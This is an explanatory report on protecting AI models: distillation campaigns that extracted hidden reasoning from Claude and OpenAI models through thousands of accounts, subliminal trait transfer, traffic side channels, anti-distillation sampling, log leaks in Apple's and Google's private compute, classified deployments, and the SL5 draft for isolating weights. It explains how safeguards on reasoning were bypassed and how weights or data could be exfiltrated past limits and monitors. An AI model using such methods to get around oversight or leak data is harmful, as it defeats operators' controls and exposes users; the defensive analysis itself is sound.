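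OpenAI made a narrower accusation at the end of September 2026. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that on 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, all using the same technique to make its models show their normally hidden reasoning. OpenAI later found over 15,000 users sending similar prompts, and it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026) reports that OpenAI couldn't determine whether all the users belonged to the same group, but tied a core of the activity to people linked to Moonshot.

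Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, so the requests from the busiest two days can't have helped train it. OpenAI says the campaign began on 1 July, which left only about two weeks for any of it to affect K3. The US government had by then accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to build K3, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* reported.

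Google also said in February that Chinese companies were collecting its models' outputs. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies in a joint advisory that had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Five of them also appear in Anthropic's accounts, and the sixth is StepFun.

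### What the accused replied

None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. China's Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest reply, after the accusations about K3. The ministry says that the accusations lack any actual evidence and amount to a double standard. It adds that many American companies have distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University).

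Some evidence supports that last point. The American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its own model, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). However, Moonshot publishes the weights of some of its models for anyone to use, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid using their models' outputs to train rivals. Critics also point out that the American companies have trained on other people's books and websites without asking, as Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes.

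The public evidence is weaker than the large request counts make it look. Outsiders can't inspect the request data behind the attributions, and Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. The counts also don't measure how much the student models improved. But it seems unlikely that anyone would send 151 million requests through fraudulent accounts if the answers weren't useful.

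### Habits that pass through lists of numbers

An answer can also carry information about a model that no reader would notice. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. After removing anything that referred to the trait, they fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. The student sometimes picked up the preference and named cats as its favourite animal.

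The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and it also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. Another group later reproduced it in Google's Gemma-3-4B.

The effect requires the teacher and the student to start from the same base model. Training on the teacher's numbers changes the student's weights slightly. If both models started with the same weights, changes that make the student's numbers more like the teacher's also tend to make its other habits more similar. With different starting weights, the same numbers change the student in ways unrelated to the teacher's habits.

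This condition limits what a competitor can gain, because a competitor's student usually starts from its own base model. This kind of copying is more of a problem inside a laboratory, where one version of a model often writes training data for the next. A guard that allowed only three-digit numbers would let this data through, as would a person checking it for references to cats.

The finding is also in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. This also makes the paper's explanation hard to check for the OpenAI models, in which Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect.

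### What the size and timing of answers reveal

Encryption hides the words of an answer from an eavesdropper, but not how many bytes travel or when. Most chat services send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, so the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets depend partly on the content. *Whisper Leak* (2025) shows that an eavesdropper can infer the topic of a user's question from these sizes and timings. Earlier attacks used the lengths of individual tokens, the total number of tokens, or timing differences caused by methods that speed up the model.

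This leak exposes the user's secrets rather than the operator's, and the eavesdropper doesn't need an account or access to the server. Someone watching the network might learn, without reading any messages, that a person is asking about a particular illness or a banned political subject.

Some providers send several tokens together, which hides the length of each one, but *Whisper Leak* reports that its method still works against them. A stronger remedy would be to send packets of equal size at regular intervals and fill any empty space with padding. For example, the front-end machine could send 200 bytes every second. The user would see the text in bursts, and a fast model would have to slow down to about 50 tokens a second. An eavesdropper could still estimate the total length of the response unless the machine also added padding at the end. Because the front end can do this outside the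 protected environment, the operator doesn't have to raise the cap on the inference servers.

### Hiding probabilities and reasoning

The simplest way to make a model harder to copy is to release less about each answer. Withholding token probabilities removes the data that Carlini and colleagues mainly relied on, though they also worked out a version of their attack for services that withhold the probabilities but still let customers adjust the scores. Withholding them does little against distillation, since a student model can learn from the text alone. It also deprives honest developers of a convenient measure of the model's confidence, which they might use to send doubtful cases to a person.

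Hiding the reasoning is more relevant to distillation. A student model learns more from a full solution than from a final answer, and the people running the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI describe worked hard to get hidden reasoning. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning. By Anthropic's account, one company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to get the full reasoning. Most failed, but the company reused the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek also got past the control.

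Anthropic has since added what it calls preserved thinking. In conversations with several turns, new accounts that use Claude through its programming interface can't change the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning. Attackers commonly make such changes to get Claude to reveal its reasoning, but an honest developer might make them too, for example to shorten a long conversation. The summaries also leave out information that honest users could use. A mathematician looking for the mistake in a failed proof, or an engineer trying to find out why an agent deleted a file, would learn more from the full reasoning.

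### Limiting accounts and looking for coordinated use

A limit on requests per account works badly against someone with thousands of accounts. The February campaigns averaged about 700 exchanges per account in total, and OpenAI's case averaged about four requests per user over two days. Some other campaigns used their accounts more heavily. Zhipu put about 770,000 exchanges through 273 accounts in ten days, or about 280 a day from each. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each. A limit of 100 a day would have forced Alibaba to find about 30,000 accounts at that peak, but it would also have stopped honest developers whose programs make thousands of requests a day.

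A research data centre can track what each researcher has taken out only if it knows who they are. For the same reason, Anthropic asks for proof of identity when an account shows signs of abuse, and bans accounts that fail to provide it. It has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which resellers had exploited most often. Much of the burden falls on honest students and small companies, who now have to show that they are genuine.

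Looking for coordinated use is more promising. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in the same patterns at the same times. A request for careful data analysis looks innocent on its own but suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. Anthropic caught MiniMax this way before MiniMax released the model it was training, although MiniMax had already collected millions of answers.

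Several practices make coordination harder to see. Resellers mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic also says that Moonshot forwarded requests from its own users to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. These requests looked like ordinary use because real people had written them for ordinary reasons. A company that buys old transcripts from a reseller, as SenseTime did, sends no new requests.

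False alarms can also affect many people. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them fraudulent. A detector that catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000 would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and about 10,000 honest ones. If the operator banned every flagged account, nearly a third of the banned accounts would be honest. The operator also has to keep and examine customers' prompts, which some businesses would rather it didn't. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described AI companies' efforts against misuse in general as a mixed success, and said they have to weigh prevention against keeping their products easy to use.

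Banning accounts doesn't necessarily stop an attacker. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. Stronger safeguards can also send an attacker to other models. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. One company's defence is therefore less effective if its competitors' defences are weaker, which gives companies a good reason to share information about attackers.

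### Making answers worse for training

An operator could also change the reasoning that users see so that it makes poor training data. Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, introduced a method that adjusts the probability of each token before the model chooses one. In simplified form, if the model gives a token the probability p, the new probability is proportional to

p × e^(λd)

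Here d estimates how much the token would harm a student that trained on it, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the next word is "So" with probability 60% and "Thus" with probability 40%, and d is 0 for "So" and 1 for "Thus". The probability of "Thus" rises to 52% if λ is 0.5, and to 83% if λ is 2. The operator estimates d by running a small model that stands in for the attacker's student, which adds computation to every answer. If the operator also uses replay verification, the verifier has to reproduce this adjustment.

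The method aims to keep the teacher's answers useful, but the reasoning can suffer. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the teacher sometimes switched to another language partway through answering an English question. A test of only the final answer would miss this, because the answer may still be right. Hartman, Choraria and Jayaraman (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, add that earlier defences often leave broken sentences and repetition. Attackers can recognise such text and discard it or ask again.

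Hartman and colleagues propose a less visible method that changes only the sentences with the most influence on the result. It consistently hindered distillation in their tests, which used teachers with about 7 and 12 billion weights and students with 1 to 3 billion. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* instead proposes rewriting the reasoning after the model has finished, so the changes can't affect whether the model finds the right answer. This method worked against students with up to 32 billion weights. The companies accused of distilling Claude train much larger models, so these results may not carry over.

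A more basic objection is that an attacker can keep training the student after distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that defences of this kind fail easily once the student is trained by reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for correct results. In a February letter to a congressional committee, quoted by Computer Weekly, OpenAI described Chinese developers as already combining distilled data with a form of reinforcement learning. Degrading the answers may still make a campaign more expensive, but an attacker might need only some extra training to undo the damage, and honest users would get the worse reasoning permanently.

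### A distilled copy and stolen weights

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two aims in stealing a model. A copy has high accuracy if it does as well as the original on some kind of task, and high fidelity if it gives nearly the same output for every input. Stolen weights give both unless the thief compresses them too far. Distillation aims for accuracy on the tasks the attacker thought to ask about. The White House science office said in April that distilled models don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

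Distilling a copy also takes more work than using stolen weights, because the attacker needs a base model, a training team and many chips, while someone with the weights needs only enough chips to run them. When the operator releases a better model, the attacker has to collect new answers to copy it. Someone who has stolen the weights can also distil from them, using every token probability and all the hidden reasoning, and no operator can cut off their access.

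Interrupting a theft of weights halfway prevents most of the harm, but interrupting distillation halfway prevents less, because half of a collection of answers is still good training data. The student model usually improves more from the first examples of a task than from later ones, so an operator who ends a campaign after 8 million exchanges instead of 16 million may prevent much less than half of the improvement.

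Neither stolen weights nor a distilled model keeps the operator's safeguards. The operator's filters run on its own servers, so they don't come with the copy. A thief with the weights can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and a distilled model may never learn to refuse them. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can pass on reasoning skills that help with dangerous work in biology or hacking, even when the collected answers contain little about either subject. If so, an operator can't make distillation safe just by blocking questions on those subjects.

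## Logs leaving Apple's Private Cloud Compute and classified deployments

Anthropic could trace the distillation campaigns because it had records of its customers' requests. Those records are hard to protect because they usually have to leave the machines that produce them to reach the engineers, auditors and investigators who need them.

### What a log of one request contains

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to read a contract and email a summary to a colleague. A full log of that request might contain:

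- the prompt, with the text of the contract
- the model's hidden reasoning
- the tool calls (commands that the model sends to other programs), here to open the file and send the email, with their results
- the answer
- any error messages, which may quote the contract
- performance counts, such as the number of tokens and the delay before the first one.

The billing department needs only token counts. An engineer fixing a fault wants the error message and the tool calls before it, and staff looking for misuse want the prompts and answers. A competitor would probably value the model's hidden reasoning most, and could get it from a stolen log without creating fraudulent accounts.

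In April 2024 the NSA, together with the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from five countries, published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which classes logs as sensitive information alongside model weights and outputs (CISA, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, 2024). It advises operators to encrypt all three in storage and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a device built to hold keys. It also advises them to log inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors. An operator who follows all of this advice ends up with a large archive that is worth stealing, and the encryption no longer protects the logs once somebody exports them and decrypts them elsewhere.

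### How much room the logs need

If full logs leave the secure environment, they take with them every prompt and a second copy of every answer sent to users. For example, if a service sends out 1 terabyte of answers a day and a tenth of the tokens it processes are output, its prompts come to about 9 terabytes a day. Its full logs would then be about 10 terabytes a day, before counting hidden reasoning.

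The table compares this with two smaller kinds of log. One has a 50-byte record for each of 500 million answers, and the other has 100 four-byte totals a minute for the whole service. The last column assumes a thief uses the whole log line and doesn't compress the weights.

| What leaves | Size per day | Time to send a 1-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| Full logs | 10 terabytes | 2.4 hours |
| One short record per answer | 25 gigabytes | 40 days |
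| Totals only | 0.6 megabytes | over 4,700 years |

Exporting full logs would therefore undo the benefit of capping and compressing the answers. Replay verification would only partly fix this, because a verifier can recompute an answer but not the prompt, which a customer chose. An intruder could put pieces of the weights in the prompt field of fake log entries, unless the operator checked each entry against the front end's record. Even the totals would let an intruder send out a 256-bit encryption key in the first minute, because the key fits into eight of them.

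### What may leave a Private Cloud Compute node

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Its main purpose is to protect users' data, including from Apple's own staff, while an AI laboratory would worry at least as much about protecting its model weights. But Apple had to solve the same problem of running a large service without leaking sensitive information through its logs.

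In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the system in 2024, its engineers describe how ordinary cloud logging goes wrong. A new version of a service may start to record sensitive data by accident, or an administrator may copy user data while trying to rescue a failing server. PCC handles a request like this:

1. The user's device checks which software the PCC servers, or nodes, are running, and encrypts the request so that only approved nodes can read it.
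2. A node decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer.
3. The node deletes the request. It also creates a new random key for its data volume at every restart and doesn't save the old one, so anything left there becomes unreadable.
4. Only "pre-specified, structured, and audited logs and metrics" may leave the node, after several layers of review.

PCC has no general-purpose logging. It also has no remote shell or interactive debugger, so an administrator can't log in to a server during an outage to investigate.

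An ordinary program might log "could not summarise letter from Dr Osei". A structured record would allow only details such as an error number, the time and the software version. This prevents many accidental leaks, but somebody has to guess in advance which facts engineers will need. If only one unusual document triggers a fault, the record may show that something failed without showing why, and the node has already deleted the document. Engineers then have to try to reproduce the fault with their own documents.

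Apple also lets outsiders check the list. It records a fingerprint of every software release in a public log from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed, and users' devices won't send data to a node unless its software's fingerprint is in the log. Adding a field to the exported records would normally require a new release, which researchers could inspect. But Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry, so a release that exported too much could run for almost three months before anyone outside Apple saw it.

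Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (October 2024) announced tools for running the node software on a Mac. Apple also published the source code of splunkloggingd, the program that filters a node's logs. Apple offers up to $50,000 for finding an accidental disclosure caused by a configuration mistake, and up to $1 million for the most serious kind of attack.

### A log sent to the wrong place

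In 2026 a researcher at Sentry Security earned $150,000 for finding a flaw in how a PCC node unpacked files during startup. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, the researcher used the flaw to plant a settings file for splunkloggingd, which then sent the node's logs to a server the researcher chose.

The values Cyber Security News lists were metadata, not the text of prompts or answers. They included the app that made the request, the type of task, request identifiers, token counts and response times. The input token count gives the length of the prompt, and *Whisper Leak* showed that sizes and timings can reveal the topic of a conversation. Apple's source code reportedly marks some of these values as unsuitable for public logging.

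The node could also still pass as genuine, because its attestation, the signed statement of which software it is running, apparently covered the approved programs but not the writable settings files that some of them read. A fixed list of fields gives little protection if an intruder can redirect the records, so an operator should either include such settings in the attestation or build the destination into the approved software.

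According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official entry for the flaw, an attacker would have needed a privileged position on the network to exploit it. The researcher tested it only in Apple's research environment, never on a live node, and Apple has fixed it. Someone outside Apple was able to find the flaw, which is some evidence that publishing the software works.

### Approved software can still keep data

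Reading the source code isn't enough to know what a server does. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that Apple publishes only some of the PCC code, and that researchers can't compile the published part into exactly the program Apple runs. They tested PCC from the outside by altering the tokens that authorise requests. The published code checks the signature on one kind of token, but the live service accepted tokens of that kind after the researchers had overwritten the signature with zeros. It also accepted "one-time" tokens between two and five times each.

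These faults don't let a stranger read anyone's requests, since a request still needs a valid one-time token. The bigger concern for logs is that each one-time token contains a number that can link it to a longer-lived token on the same device, so anyone with both tokens could tell which requests came from that device. Apple reduces this risk by giving the parts needed for linking only to the node that handles the request. A log that recorded those parts would make users easier to track, even if it contained no names.

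Dittmar and colleagues also found that PCC's responses didn't depend on earlier requests, as expected if PCC doesn't retain them. The test can't rule out that a node keeps data without using it in later responses.

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, demonstrated this on a small scale. They wrote two programs that process photographs, entered both in a mock transparency log and ran 27 photographs through each. Both passed the same checks and returned identical pictures, but one also kept a gradient, the list of adjustments a training step would make to a model's weights.

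A gradient looks like harmless arithmetic, but it can contain the whole input. Let x be the list of pixel values, and let wᵢ and bᵢ be the weights and the constant term of one unit in the model's first layer. If E is the training error and δᵢ says how strongly E depends on that unit's total, then

∂E/∂wᵢ = δᵢ · x and ∂E/∂bᵢ = δᵢ

Dividing the first by the second gives x, as long as δᵢ isn't zero. Husain and Nguyen recovered their 64 × 64 pictures almost perfectly from about 48 kilobytes of gradient. A colour picture of that size also takes up 48 kilobytes if each colour value has four bytes, so the program had in effect stored the picture in another form.

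The experiment doesn't show that Apple keeps any data, because Husain and Nguyen didn't use Apple's system and approved the dishonest program themselves. A program on Apple's list would also have to get past researchers who can inspect it. Husain and Nguyen recommend restricting what approved software may store and send, and disclosing any data it retains. Keeping records small also helps, because a program would need about a thousand 50-byte records to smuggle out one such gradient.

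### PCC moves to Google's data centres

Checking the software became more work in June 2026, when Apple announced that some PCC requests would run on Google Cloud with Nvidia and Intel chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises that the core requirements will stay the same and that Apple devices will still trust only software Apple has approved. For parts that could leak user data if tampered with, attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview.

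ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, found that Apple also revised its security guide on 7 July. The contents page now lists an agent that holds conversations and uses tools "with bounded cross-request state". This may not be a new feature, but an agent that keeps any information between requests has to hold user data longer than a service that deletes everything after answering.

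Tool calls can also leak data, because a search query sent to an outside server may reveal what the user asked. ConductAtlas's list also includes private information retrieval, a cryptographic way to fetch a record from such a server without revealing which record it was.

### Google removes the variable text

Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. One use is summarizing recordings on Pixel phones (Google, *Private AI Compute*). The service hides users' IP addresses and allows no shell access on the machines that run the models, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025).

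Apple specifies what log data may leave, while Google marks any processing that handles user data and removes the risky parts of the log messages it produces, keeping only text that a programmer typed into the code. The message "could not summarise letter from Dr Osei" would become "could not summarise letter from", which is more helpful to an engineer than an error number. However, the choice of message can also reveal information about the user. If the code contains a separate fixed message for each of 1,000 medical conditions, the one that appears conveys almost 10 bits about the user without containing any user text.

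The security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing the service for Google. Its public summary, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), reports that Google had switched off core dumps, the memory images that can expose secrets after a crash. But the crash investigation tool still displayed the programs' error output, and the reviewers advised Google to demonstrate that no private data could appear there. Google replied that its redaction already addressed this. It acknowledged that a bug could defeat the redaction and that someone could deliberately bypass or disable it, though it expected code review to catch the deliberate changes.

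The reviewers couldn't verify all of this themselves. They lacked the permissions to test the crash settings, so they watched over a shared screen while Google made each of three programs crash. They couldn't check whether user data reached any other program. They concluded that the design protects users well against rogue employees, but that Google as an organisation could still extract the data if it decided to. Apple has a similar power in principle, since it makes the node hardware for its own data centres and approves all the software, but it publishes more for outsiders to examine. At the time of the review, Google published only fingerprints of its server programs and planned to allow inspection later.

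### OpenAI's model on Venado

Apple and Google each own both the model and the machines it runs on. On a classified network, the model and the machines may belong to different parties, each with information to keep from the other.

In a deal announced on 30 January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to put one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). Scientists from three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it (OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that Venado had moved to a classified network earlier that year and was running OpenAI's o3. The Pentagon's 2026 agreements with AI companies extend the use of commercial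 models on classified networks and raise the same problem.

The government has to protect the prompts. A physicist's question can be classified even when the answer is in a textbook, because the question shows what the laboratory is working on. Under the "no write down" rule, a log of classified prompts must be classified at least as highly as the prompts, so a company can't simply collect it in its usual monitoring system.

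The developer has to protect weights that sit on somebody else's computer. Encrypting the stored copy helps if a disk is stolen, but the machine must decrypt the weights to use them, and the host's administrators control the machine. The isolation helps in one respect, because the model's answers don't go out to millions of anonymous customers. But a disk that has held classified data can't normally go back to a company, so the developer has to trust the host to destroy old copies.

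### Monitoring a model that its developer can't watch

There are several ways to look for misuse on such a network, but each requires the developer or the host to rely on the other. The developer could send employees with security clearances to work inside. They could read the prompts if the host agreed they needed to, but they couldn't describe a worrying case to colleagues without clearance. The host could instead monitor its own users. A weapons laboratory has a strong reason to catch an employee stealing secrets, but much less reason to report a use its managers approved even though the developer's terms forbid it.

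The developer could also install an automatic filter and receive only the number of prompts it flags. This reveals very little, perhaps too little to be useful. Suppose scientists send a million prompts a month and the filter wrongly flags one in a thousand. In a month with no misuse, the developer would see about 1,000 flags, give or take about 30 by chance, so it couldn't distinguish 20 real cases of misuse from chance variation. Reviewers inside the deployment could read the flagged prompts and report only confirmed cases, but then the developer has to trust the reviewers.

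Even a total may be sensitive. If a military headquarters suddenly asks for far more translations from one language, anyone who sees the total could suspect an operation. The host might therefore release totals only every few months, which would be too late to stop an abuse in progress.

Updates are easier to arrange because they travel inward. The developer can sign a new model or filter, and the host can check the signature, test the update, and bring it in on a disk or through a data diode. But when the developer finds a way past its safeguards, it can fix its public service the same day, while the isolated copy stays vulnerable until the host installs the update. Fault reports have to travel outward. Staff inside could write an unclassified example that triggers the same fault and have somebody approve it for release, although some faults may occur only with the classified material.

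### What an investigator loses

Return to the agent with the contract, and suppose that it emailed the summary to the wrong person. An investigator outside the boundary would have different evidence under each policy for releasing logs:

| Policy | What the investigator gets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | The time and type of each tool call, and any error number | The address, the contract and the reason for the mistake |
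| Totals only | The number of emails sent that day | Any trace of this email |
| Redaction | The order of events, without names or user text | Whether the address was wrong |
| Delayed human review | The full record, if a reviewer approves it | Time, during which the agent may repeat the mistake |
| Inspection inside the boundary | Everything, but only on site | A copy to compare with other records or show to outside experts |

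Fixed fields seem the best choice for logging routine faults. They limit both the size and the content of a leak, and a guard can check them automatically. They work poorly for investigating a new kind of attack, because nobody will have created a field for it.

Totals are enough for planning capacity and noticing sudden changes. They need precautions that research data centres use, such as minimum group sizes or added noise. Either precaution may hide a problem that affects only a few users.

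Redaction preserves more detail in the logs but fails less safely, because whatever the filter misses gets out. It also doesn't remove data that an intruder has hidden in the parts it leaves unredacted. Delayed review suits secrets that expire, such as the date of a convoy, but model weights may stay valuable for longer than anyone is willing to wait. Like any human check, it also works only for selected cases.

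Inspecting logs inside the secure environment loses the least evidence, provided the logs still exist. PCC deletes its requests, which protects privacy but would leave an investigator with nothing to inspect. An operator worried about stolen weights can't do the same, because replay verification needs the prompt, the answer and the seed, and finding a distillation campaign may require weeks of requests. Such an operator could send out totals and short records continuously, keep the full logs inside for a fixed period, and require two people to open them. NCC Group's summary mentions a similar two-person rule for any crash dumps at Google. Somebody could then check the investigators' findings before the findings leave the environment, as research data centres do.

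## The SL5 draft standard for isolating model weights

A laboratory that keeps its full logs inside a secure environment, where investigators can read them on site, still has to decide how that environment connects to everything outside it. The most detailed public plan for these connections is SL5, a draft standard from March 2026. Its name comes from a scale of five security levels published in 2024.

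### Five levels of attacker

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from governments, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It then defined each security level by the attackers a system at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Example of a limit on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Sensitive data stays on internal systems |
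| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights are on servers only, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits total output, for example to 5% of the weights' size per year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights are on an isolated network, or in a sealed device that can't output them |

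For training and research at the top level, RAND favours an isolated network. Staff would rarely take data out of it, and several people would have to approve each removal. The data would travel on encrypted, easily destroyed media that can hold at most a hundredth of the weights, and no more than 50 gigabytes a month could leave by all routes combined. The network could have external connections only for uses that are critical to production, so anyone with another use would have to come to the building.

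RAND suggests serving customers from a device like the hardware security modules that hold encryption keys, but large enough to contain the whole model. The device would answer prompts and accept limited fine-tuning, but its hardware would have no way to output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

A thief who could use the full 50-gigabyte monthly allowance would have a 1-terabyte model in 20 months, compared with 20 years under the SL4 example limit of 5% a year. SL5 includes every SL4 control, so the stricter limit would still apply to any network line. The monthly allowance also covers discs and paper, which people have to approve one by one.

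RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

### The network and the enclaves inside it

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public. The attacker may spend years on one operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion and access that its government has built up over decades. They wrote the standard mainly for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. They expect such a laboratory to earn more from a model's research than from selling its answers, which explains many of their choices.

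Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It adds to a NIST catalogue of security controls and keeps the catalogue's numbering, so the rule on outgoing data is called SC-7(10).

The outermost layer is physical. All the equipment stands in "Red Zones", shielded rooms without windows or wireless devices, where at least two authorised people must be present at all times. The SL5 network connects these rooms and is "air-gapped", meaning it has no connection to any outside network. It may still span several sites, including an office in a city such as San Francisco, if every site follows the same rules. Encrypted links join the sites, and each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a flaw. An attacker could still target these links.

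This network contains the weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks that hold the protected weights and every system that needs direct access to them. These systems are used to train, fine-tune, or run the model, or to study its internal workings.

An enclave runs only approved code. Somebody has to test and cryptographically sign each program, and the AI chips check the signature before running it. Researchers can't open an interactive session in an enclave. They can do that elsewhere on the SL5 network, where research stays fast because people and AI models may run unreviewed code on confined machines that have few privileges and can't reach the weights.

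Each enclave must be in a single facility, though the draft does not specify whether it needs its own building, its own room or only its own rack. A company may have several enclaves, but it may not connect them directly over a network. Any transfer above an enclave's outgoing limit must be made on encrypted physical media.

### What SC-7(10) requires

NIST's original control requires an organisation to prevent data theft and to test whether it has succeeded. Thiergart and colleagues add a physical limit on how fast data can flow out of each enclave. Hardware must enforce the limit, so that an intruder with full control of the software can't raise it. They want it low enough that nobody could take the weights within an acceptable time, even if the theft went unnoticed.

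The operator also has to count outgoing data, look for unusual traffic and hidden messages, and respond to alarms. These measures might catch a thief early, but the security of the weights isn't supposed to depend on them.

The draft gives no figure for the limit and lists it as an open question. For a 1-terabyte model, RAND's example limit of 5% of the model's size a year would allow 50 gigabytes a year, or about 137 megabytes a day (1.6 kilobytes per second). If a thief could compress the weights 16-fold, as Brown and colleagues did with a small model, stealing them would still take 15 months, even using the whole allowance.

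For limits at SL3, RAND recommends treating the model as at least ten times smaller than it is, because a thief may need only a rough copy or part of the file. The daily allowance would then fall to about 14 megabytes, and stealing the compressed weights would take over 12 years.

All of this depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, as Thiergart and colleagues state. If it isn't, the operator needs "alternative controls", which they don't specify.

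The condition may be hard to meet in the kind of laboratory the draft is meant for. If a model runs in the enclave but works as a research agent on machines outside it, every command it writes has to cross the boundary. If each agent sends out 100,000 four-byte tokens a day, the 137 megabytes would be enough for about 340 agents. A company with fully automated research might want to run many thousands.

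The draft suggests several ways to make room:

- Delete the model's reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.
- Combine many results into a summary, or extract only the necessary facts.
- Move systems that exchange a lot of data with the model into the enclave.
- Let the model write only a high-level plan, and have less capable models outside the enclave carry it out.

The operator could also compress what remains, for example with a weaker model on both sides of the boundary.

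These savings have drawbacks. Moving a system inside adds software that needs review to a place that is supposed to contain as little as possible. Sending out plans greatly reduces the amount of data that leaves, but a plan may contain the laboratory's best ideas, which then sit in the less strictly controlled part of the network.

### A checkpoint, an experiment result and a log

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training, so that a crash doesn't waste months of work. Ordinarily it never has to leave the enclave. Suppose, though, that the company wants to continue the training at a second site. At 137 megabytes a day, a 1-terabyte checkpoint would take 20 years to send, so staff have to carry it:

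1. Two people authorise the copy. At least one must be a "custodian", the draft's highest category of staff.
2. The first enclave encrypts the checkpoint and writes it to a disk.
3. Staff take the disk to the second site, with physical safeguards on the way.
4. The second enclave loads the encrypted file, and the AI chips decrypt it inside their own protected memory.

Moving the weights on a disk bypasses the data limit, so the security of the transfer depends on the people involved and on the decryption key, which is small enough to be sent out without exceeding the limit. The draft therefore requires each AI chip in an enclave to have its own key storage that the host computer can't read. A thief with the disk and full control of the host should still be unable to decrypt the checkpoint.

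The route an experiment's results take depends on whether the experiment uses the protected weights. If the protected model proposes trying a new training method on a small, unprotected model, a 20-kilobyte plan can leave the enclave. Another model then writes the code and runs it on a confined machine. The results can return without counting against the allowance, which covers only outgoing data.

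A study of the protected model has to run inside the enclave. A researcher might want to record the model's internal numbers as it processes text. With 100 layers, 10,000 numbers per layer and two bytes per number, each token would produce 2 megabytes of data. A million tokens would produce 2 terabytes, twice the size of the model. The researcher would instead submit a program that calculates a summary inside the enclave, and receive perhaps a 10-kilobyte table.

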